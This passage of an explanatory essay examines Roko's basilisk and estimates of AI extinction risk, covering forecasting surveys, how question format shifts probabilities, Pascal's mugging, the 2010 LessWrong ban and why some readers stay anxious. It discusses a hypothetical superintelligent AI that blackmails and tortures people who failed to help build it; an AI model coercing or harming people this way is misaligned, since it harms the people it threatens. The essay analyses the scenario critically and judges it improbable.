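The institute also asked 912 college graduates its extinction questions. They first answered in percentages, and their estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Researchers then gave them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

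| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. Judged by expected deaths, AI would be one of the most urgent problems in the world at the first probability but might rank below bee stings at the second, at least if we ignore future generations.

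Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He suspects that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2 percent and one in 300,000. He also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would wipe out humanity at around 15 percent.

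The survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. The examples clearly had some influence, because when the researchers removed the least likely ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no idea of the probability, or they may have wanted to give the lowest answer available. The format could matter too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that "1 in 20 people" generally sounds riskier than "5%". People who want to convey that something is very unlikely may therefore pick a smaller number when answering in odds, but this is unlikely to explain a number 750,000 times smaller.

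A list of rare accidents can pull people's answers down just as a percentage scale can keep them up, and nobody knows the right answer, so the lower figures may not be the more carefully considered ones. As of 2024, the institute had not repeated the exercise with superforecasters or experts. They would probably be less easily swayed, but even if the format changed their answers by a factor of only 1,000, their estimates of 0.38 percent and 3 percent would be unreliable.

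Researchers can test people on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, and see which way of asking gets the most accurate answers. One difficulty, according to Morris (2023) in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, is that people mostly ignore very unlikely events but overestimate their likelihood when asked about them, so the question itself changes the estimate. A method that works for bee stings might also fail for the basilisk, because people have no experience of it.

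Morris mentions an argument for caution. If forecasters can't tell a probability of 0.000001 percent from one of 0.001 percent, perhaps we should treat the first as the second. A reader replied that people probably overstate such small probabilities more often than they understate them, since they rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001 percent and may say 0.001 percent for anything that seems very improbable. If so, treating the lower figure as the higher one would exaggerate most risks.

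### Is a bad number better than none?

Some critics would reject such numbers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* asks how readers would react to a prediction that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing within ten years. They would ask for the evidence, because stating a probability doesn't make it credible. Most quantitative forecasts come from a method that someone has checked, but estimates of the chance of extinction from AI don't, and the essay argues that governments shouldn't base costly policies on them.

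*Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper that compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, takes nearly the opposite view. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that when people have to choose, even if only between acting and doing nothing, rough expert judgment is all they have. The paper also denies that worrying about AI is a Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. For the college graduates, at least, the size of those probabilities depended on how the institute asked the question.

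Rough probabilities are harder to justify for the basilisk than for a rocket. The *Challenger* engineers knew a great deal about rockets, but nobody knows nearly as much about how a superintelligent AI would treat people who didn't help to create it. Someone who hears the argument still has to decide whether to donate, but a probability they made up adds nothing to the reasons they already had.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

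Some people avoid surveys and argue that a disaster is nearly impossible. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that such an argument gives the probability of the disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

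where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, and you think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, you think the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The two terms are then:

- Sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- Flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

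The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so lowering the report's estimate further would barely change the total.

A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

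*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. A physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10^−40. Even if the reasoning had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw brought a one in a million chance of disaster, the chance of disaster would be 10^−12, which is still reassuring but is 10^28 times the physicist's figure.

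One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. The same doubt lowers an estimate that is close to 100 percent.

Allowing for a flawed argument can raise or lower your estimate of the basilisk's threat. Suppose you are 95 percent sure of the argument that an AI gains nothing by carrying out a threat if people can't tell it from a bluff, and that this argument, if sound, makes punishment practically impossible. If you give punishment a one in 1,000 chance when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is one in 20,000, small enough for Buffon to ignore, but not for Condorcet. A frightened reader might instead think that Roko's argument, if sound, makes punishment 99.9 percent certain. If 99 in 100 untested philosophical arguments of this kind are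 flawed, and punishment again has a one in 1,000 chance when the argument fails, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1.1 percent.

In each case, the result depends heavily on how likely punishment is if the argument fails, and the one in 1,000 figure is invented. People can make a better estimate for the collider, because they know a lot about physics even if one calculation is wrong. Using independent arguments also helps. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and don't share a mistake, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Someone who relies on the bluffing argument, the resources torture would use and a policy of refusal has more protection than someone who relies on only one, but all three depend on guesses about how an AI would reason.

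The formula makes it hard to reject a mugger's promise just by giving it a tiny probability. Under the leverage penalty, the chance that he can save a googolplex lives is one in a googolplex. But suppose there is a one in a trillion chance that the reasoning behind the penalty is wrong, and a one in a trillion chance that he is honest if it is. His promise then has a probability of 10^−24, and the expected number of lives saved is still enormous. Anyone who wants to refuse him needs another reason, such as a limit on how much an outcome can matter.

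### Sounding absurd

Most people who hear about the basilisk reject it without estimating its probability, because it sounds ridiculous or like the plot of a film. Yudkowsky uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of treating whatever sounds absurd as false. The heuristic is quick and usually right, and it protects people from false claims about perpetual-motion machines and men with magic powers.

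Yudkowsky also describes where the heuristic fails. A rising balloon sounds absurd to someone who has only seen objects fall, but anyone who knows why objects fall can work out that a helium balloon will rise. Knowledge of how something works should override how absurd it sounds. The heuristic is also unreliable over long periods, because much of ordinary life today would have sounded absurd a century ago.

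So absurdity is better evidence against Pascal's mugger, whose claims contradict well-tested physics, than against a prediction about technology in 2060. The basilisk is somewhere in between. A very capable AI no longer sounds absurd, but an AI that tortures people over how much they once donated does, and we have no well-tested theory of AI motives to check that impression against.

Resemblance to fiction is weaker evidence. Writers pick machines that want revenge because audiences enjoy them, so people would probably tell such stories whether or not any machine will ever behave that way. The story's popularity therefore gives us almost no reason to believe or disbelieve it.

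### Counting the steps

A more careful objection is that the basilisk needs many things to be true at once. These probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it hold:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligent AI that can find out what you knew | 20% |
| It chooses whole policies instead of single acts | 30% |
| It concludes that punishing people is worth the resources | 5% |
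| It uses torture and not something milder | 20% |
| It counts you among those who should have helped | 50% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.03 percent, or about one in 3,300. This may be surprising, since only the third step looks especially unlikely. Detailed stories tend to feel more probable than they are. Tversky and Kahneman found that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations than other forecasters gave to a break in relations alone. Writing out the steps helps correct this error.

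Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. To catch a train tomorrow, you need your alarm to go off, the bus to come, the ticket machine to work and so on. If you list ten such steps and give each a cautious 90 percent, your chance of catching the train comes out at 35 percent. At 99 percent each, it is 90 percent. Small errors in the same direction compound, and someone who wants a lower answer can always split a step in two.

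People also tend to forget that the steps in a scenario can be correlated and that an outcome can come about in more than one way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that gave a 7 percent chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, because several demanding requirements all had to be met. One was that a particular project would develop its products in time, although somebody else might develop them instead. Another was that officials would measure the fall, which affects whether anyone can confirm the result more than whether people catch colds.

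A detailed scenario can also get details wrong and still be roughly right. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about AI published in 2025, would get a tiny probability if we multiplied the probabilities of its steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. They helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own predictions. Still, the scenario would be roughly right if its events happened a year or two late.

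The product of the five steps therefore covers only Roko's version of the basilisk. An AI might punish people for other reasons, such as having opposed it. But those possibilities give people no particular reason to donate, so they add more to the general risk from AI than to the force of Roko's threat.

### Arguments nobody can refute

Many people who can't say what is wrong with the mugger's argument still keep their money. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls this epistemic learned helplessness and thinks it is often wise. He describes being convinced by a crank's history of the ancient world, then by its critics, then by the crank's replies. He realised that in this field false arguments persuaded him as easily as true ones, so being persuaded was no reason to change his mind. He lists Pascal's mugging among the ideas he had never heard anyone coherently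 refute or seen anyone live by.

Suppose your credence in some strange conclusion is one in 10,000, and then you hear an argument for it that you can't refute. If you would fail to refute 80 percent of the sound arguments in this field and 80 percent of the unsound ones, your failure isn't evidence for the conclusion, and your credence should stay at one in 10,000. If you would fail to refute 90 percent of the sound ones but only 30 percent of the unsound ones, it should rise to about three in 10,000. A trained physicist hearing an argument about physics is in the second situation, while most people hearing about acausal threats are much closer to the first.

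This is the best of the three informal reasons, and it is even stronger when the person making the argument stands to gain, because a mugger will use whichever argument people find hardest to answer, whether or not it is true.

Keeping your original credence may not be enough, because that credence may be too high. A person who began with one in 10,000 and thinks the torture would be a million times as bad as donating still has the same problem. This policy also gives people an excuse to ignore anything they would prefer not to believe, including correct arguments from experts. Alexander accepts that somebody has to take strange arguments seriously, or nobody would find out which ones are right.

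### How dismissed forecasts turned out

Recent progress in AI has made it harder to dismiss claims because they sound strange. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In the institute's 2022 tournament, experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent.

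In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called a similar 2025 prediction by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt "pure fantasy".

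Careful models did not always do better. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at a respected 2020 report that put human-level AI in the 2050s. Most of the report's assumptions held up, but its date now looks about twenty years too late.

Skilled people can therefore be far too confident that something won't happen. The evidence against them is weaker than it looks, though, because the questions were closely related. One burst of progress made many forecasts wrong together, so they don't count as many separate mistakes. Unlike anyone estimating the odds of the basilisk, the forecasters also had a relevant trend to work from. AI was already getting better at mathematics, and people who took that seriously did relatively well.

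Bold forecasts about AI fail too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones by September 2026. Four had missed, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Some predictions are merely early, and Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

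Predictions of doom have a much worse record, and anyone who had bet against all of them would have done very well. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end in October 1844. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Some people feared that the collider near Geneva would destroy the Earth, but it has been running for years without doing so.

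We would see a long list of failed extinction predictions whether the risk was high or low, because nobody would be here to count one that came true. We can learn more from predictions of lesser disasters, which leave survivors. Ehrlich's failure counts against his methods, but the experts who had warned of a major pandemic for years before 2020 were right.

The 2022 tournament illustrates why a good record of scepticism may not mean much. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts "no disaster" will score very well until the first disaster, and we can't tell from that score how likely a disaster is.

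### Separating the story from the estimate

Someone has to imagine a risk before anyone can estimate it, but a vivid story can make people overestimate it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) therefore proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would start again.

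The proposal divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. An analyst who relies only on history leaves out the first two groups. Writing scenarios moves events from the first group to the second, where underwriters can assess them. Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, using scenarios gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than using history alone. They also expect the method to limit pessimism, because underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability even if it is well told.

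The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 in the morning, with a light wind from the southwest. It did not ask them how likely the attack was. Insurers know what buildings and medical care cost, but they have no comparable data on how often an AI will do something unprecedented. An underwriter who has to name a probability may be as sensitive to the format as the college graduates were.

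Having different people invent the details and judge their likelihood should still help with a story like the basilisk. Someone who lies awake over it does both, and each new detail makes the story more vivid. An independent person could compare it with a hundred other strange stories, estimate its probability in both percentages and odds, and check whether the two agree. Yudkowsky would presumably object to anyone inventing the details, since he thought that imagining a distant blackmailer in detail was the only thing that could give it a motive.

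## Why do a few people find these scenarios hard to dismiss?

Most people who worry about Roko's basilisk stop within an hour, but a few keep worrying even after reading the arguments against it. These people often seem to be prone to anxiety or obsessive doubt. Further explanation helps them little, because they want certainty and nobody can be certain about an AI that doesn't exist yet. Almost all the evidence concerns the basilisk, since few people worry about Newcomb's problem.

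### What happened after the 2010 post

Roko himself reported the first case. He wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had worried about the idea so much that they had terrible nightmares. The person wished to remain anonymous, so outsiders know very little about the case. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* had the impression that the person had very strong emotions and was prone to anxiety and obsession.

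Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot and writing partly in capital letters. LessWrong's account reprints the comment, which gives two reasons for removing the post: it could give people nightmares, and it could give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. Yudkowsky deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from the forum for several years.

The ban made the basilisk famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, that the forum's users believed in the danger. LessWrong users couldn't discuss the subject on their own forum, so RationalWiki remained the main source on it for years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate published an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Roko as wishing he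 had never learned about any of these ideas.

Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had been foolish to yell at Roko. He said he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but feared that some variant of it might work. He was also shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it publicly. He said his mistake was not making clear that his anger didn't mean he agreed. The confusion is understandable, because he had written in his original comment that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do extremely evil things.

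Yudkowsky also argued that the probability of the threat was irrelevant, because reading about it could not benefit anyone. If a precaution has no downside, even a minute chance of harm is reason enough to take it. But the ban did have a downside, because it brought the idea to many people who would otherwise never have heard of it. Bans may still work more often than this case suggests, since, as one of Bensinger's readers pointed out, nobody hears about the successful ones.

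### How many people believed it?

Slate claimed that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the threat requires. In a passage quoted in the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, it also reported that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown, though Roko had mentioned only one person. LessWrong's account says that publications repeating the claim of widespread belief cited no evidence except the forum's own moderation.

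The forum has an interest in denying the claim, but a 2016 survey of its current and former readers mostly supports the denial. Of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion on Roko's argument, 72 percent said it was incorrect and 5 percent said it was correct. Eight of the 75 people who said it was correct had also said they didn't know what the argument was. The other 23 percent thought the argument was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. A critic could count them as believers too, bringing the total to more than a quarter of the sample, but they evidently didn't think the threat was real.

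The survey also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about the basilisk:

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

About half of respondents had worried at least briefly, but 79 percent said no when asked separately whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Many presumably didn't count a few seconds of worry as anxiety. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler writes that the basilisk caused uproar and anxiety on the forum. Her account is compatible with the survey if most of the anxiety was brief.

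People who had worried were about twice as likely as others to donate to Yudkowsky's institute, but their most common donation was $10. Someone who expected to be tortured for keeping any disposable income would surely give more. These donors may have given because they worried about AI in general.

There is little sign that people skipped the questions about the basilisk out of fear, since only eight people skipped the first one and then answered the question after that section. A badly frightened person might still have avoided the survey altogether.

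### What the moderators see

Raemon, the LessWrong moderator, writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user arrives and posts about being worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other people explain why there is no need to worry, and the user then asks about a special case the explanation didn't cover. Raemon has the impression that no amount of explanation satisfies these users, because they still suspect that they have misunderstood something and might still be vulnerable.

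This is a moderator's observation, not a study. Moderators see the people who post, but not those who worry in silence or who are reassured by a single explanation. Still, one comment on Raemon's guide fits the description closely. The commenter had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months and had recently spent days reading about it, but still felt stuck. Their main fear was that they had already thought about it in too much detail.

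Raemon suggests that a distressed person consider several explanations for their interest in the basilisk. The question might be important, or they might be curious about the philosophy. They might be in a spiral of anxiety that no longer has much to do with finding out whether the threat is real, or they might have attached an unrelated anxiety to the basilisk. He thinks anxiety is the more likely explanation for people who are distressed, but admits that it is hard for them to tell.

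He advises breaking the loop instead of trying to finish the analysis. He recommends sleep, exercise, friends, a more interesting subject and, if the thoughts persist, a therapist or psychiatrist. He calls these first guesses and says he has never seen anyone who was really worried stop worrying.

### Intolerance of uncertainty

Worry seems to matter more here than probability estimates, as in the insurance experiments, and clinical research helps explain why some people worry so persistently. Intolerance of uncertainty is psychologists' term for a lasting difficulty in coping with missing information. *Transdiagnostic factors in symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress*, a 2023 review, divides it into a desire to know what will happen and a tendency to become paralysed when one doesn't know.

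The basilisk is a bad subject for someone who can't accept any remaining possibility that a threat is real. Suppose each good answer rules out half of the remaining ways the threat could be real. After ten answers, about a thousandth of the original possibility is left. Most people would have lost interest long before then, but this person will keep asking questions.

The closest parallel in the research is probably cyberchondria, in which people search for health information online and become more anxious as they read. *Health-Related Internet Use and Cyberchondria in Adolescents* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.55 between cyberchondria and intolerance of uncertainty in a population-based survey, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 after controlling for time spent searching. A correlation of that size is substantial, but it accounts for only about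 18 percent of the differences between people.

Intolerance of uncertainty was also strongly related to how bad searching made the adolescents feel, but less strongly to excessive searching. After the adjustment for time, excessive searching correlated only with feeling unable to act under uncertainty, at 0.24. The survey measured everything at once, so it can't show whether intolerance of uncertainty leads to distressing searches or the other way round.

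*Dispositional factors in the explanation of symptoms of depression, anxiety, health anxiety* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found the trait had similar associations with depression, generalised anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so it isn't specific to one of them. This fits Raemon's suggestion that some worried newcomers were already anxious for other reasons.

In the 2016 survey, respondents with anxiety disorders, especially OCD, were much more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk. Autistic respondents were also more likely to have felt anxious, but the difference was smaller. This suggests that OCD is a better predictor of the anxiety than autism, although the Slate article quoted a friend of its writer who called belief in the basilisk a "referendum on autism".

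It is harder to say which part of intolerance of uncertainty keeps people stuck. Among OCD patients in *Associations between childhood trauma, intolerance of uncertainty, and symptom severity* (2026), the desire to know and the tendency to become paralysed correlated at 0.73, so people who score high on one usually score high on the other. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relationships between different components of intolerance of uncertainty* that total scores hide such distinctions, so they analysed the components separately in data from 1,529 people.

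This research supports Raemon's description of the loop better than it supports his advice for escaping it. None of these studies tested whether people feel better if they stop reading, and trying not to think about something can backfire. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear. They couldn't stop, and when later allowed to think about it, they did so more than people who had never tried to suppress the thought. Raemon concedes in his guide that such advice is hard to follow, which is presumably why he offers other things to think about.

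Therapists who treat OCD usually ask people to let the unwanted thought come and to resist checking it or seeking reassurance. This fits Raemon's advice to leave the analysis unfinished, but it doesn't involve pushing the thought away. Raemon also suggests asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations. Without that limit, the conversations could become another way of seeking reassurance. One reader adds that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.

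### Has fear of the basilisk led to violence?

Some press coverage mentions the basilisk in connection with the Zizians, outsiders' name for a small group that news reports link to six violent deaths in the United States. Longreads' *The delirious violent impossible true story of the Zizians* (2025) includes it among the ideas that make the group's story hard to explain. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the blogger known as Ziz had been preoccupied with it and came to believe that continuing to try to save the world would lead to torture by a coalition of unfriendly AIs. This is almost the reverse of Roko's threat, which targeted people who did too little.

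The reports are evidence that someone held a frightening belief, but they don't show that the belief led to any of the deaths. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven people with ties to the group were in jail and that none of their cases had gone to trial. One of them had pleaded not guilty to murdering a border agent in Vermont. NHPR's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) describes online writings by the group that also cover radical veganism and gender identity, so blaming the deaths on the basilisk would be guesswork.

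### Is it reasonable not to think about it?

Raemon argues that people should stop thinking about acausal extortion either way, because thinking about it is dangerous if the risk is real, and worrying about it is mostly a waste of time if it isn't. But this leaves out a possibility he lists himself, that extortion is likely and people can do something practical to prevent it. In that case, more thought might help.

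Further thought is useful only if it could change what a person does. Someone who will refuse all such threats, whatever they read next, gains nothing from another month of reading. For anyone else, reading may have a tiny chance of revealing some protection and a tiny chance of creating the danger, and nobody knows which is larger. But the month of anxiety is certain, so a distressed person has a good reason to stop, even without an answer to every special case.

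One of Raemon's readers expects worried people to resent this advice because it doesn't tell them whether the threat is real. The reader replies that no available theory can settle the question, so people have to stop when they can't learn more with feasible effort, even if they still don't know enough. Many questions would be enormously important if anyone could make progress on them.

This reasoning could also excuse people from thinking about real dangers. Raemon believes AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and he thinks people should take that in and then decide what to do. He acknowledges that newcomers may find the case for that risk as bewildering as the case for acausal extortion, so bewilderment is not a good reason to ignore either. A better reason to treat them differently is that people can study AI systems and argue about policy, but nobody can study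 the AI supposedly making the threat.

The claim that attention creates the danger deserves particular suspicion, because it discourages people from checking it. The writer of a chain letter can use the same trick by promising bad luck to anyone who doubts it. Anyone can attach such a warning to a false claim, so the warning is no evidence that the threat is real. The ban on LessWrong also stopped users from explaining why they had rejected Roko's argument, so frightened readers had less chance to learn that most people who understood it were not afraid.

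The claim can also make anxiety worse. The commenter who had worried for ten months feared they had already thought too much, and advice to stop thinking can't undo that. It might help to argue that an AI gains nothing by carrying out a threat that people can't tell from a bluff. People can examine that argument without imagining any particular blackmailer in detail.

People who find these scenarios hard to dismiss can also let others examine the argument. Raemon says he knows about 100 people who take acausal trade seriously but don't worry about extortion. His acquaintances aren't a random sample, and anyone the subject badly frightened may have stopped discussing it. But someone who can't judge the argument and has already spent weeks on it will probably learn more from knowing that these 100 people aren't worried than from reading another explanation.
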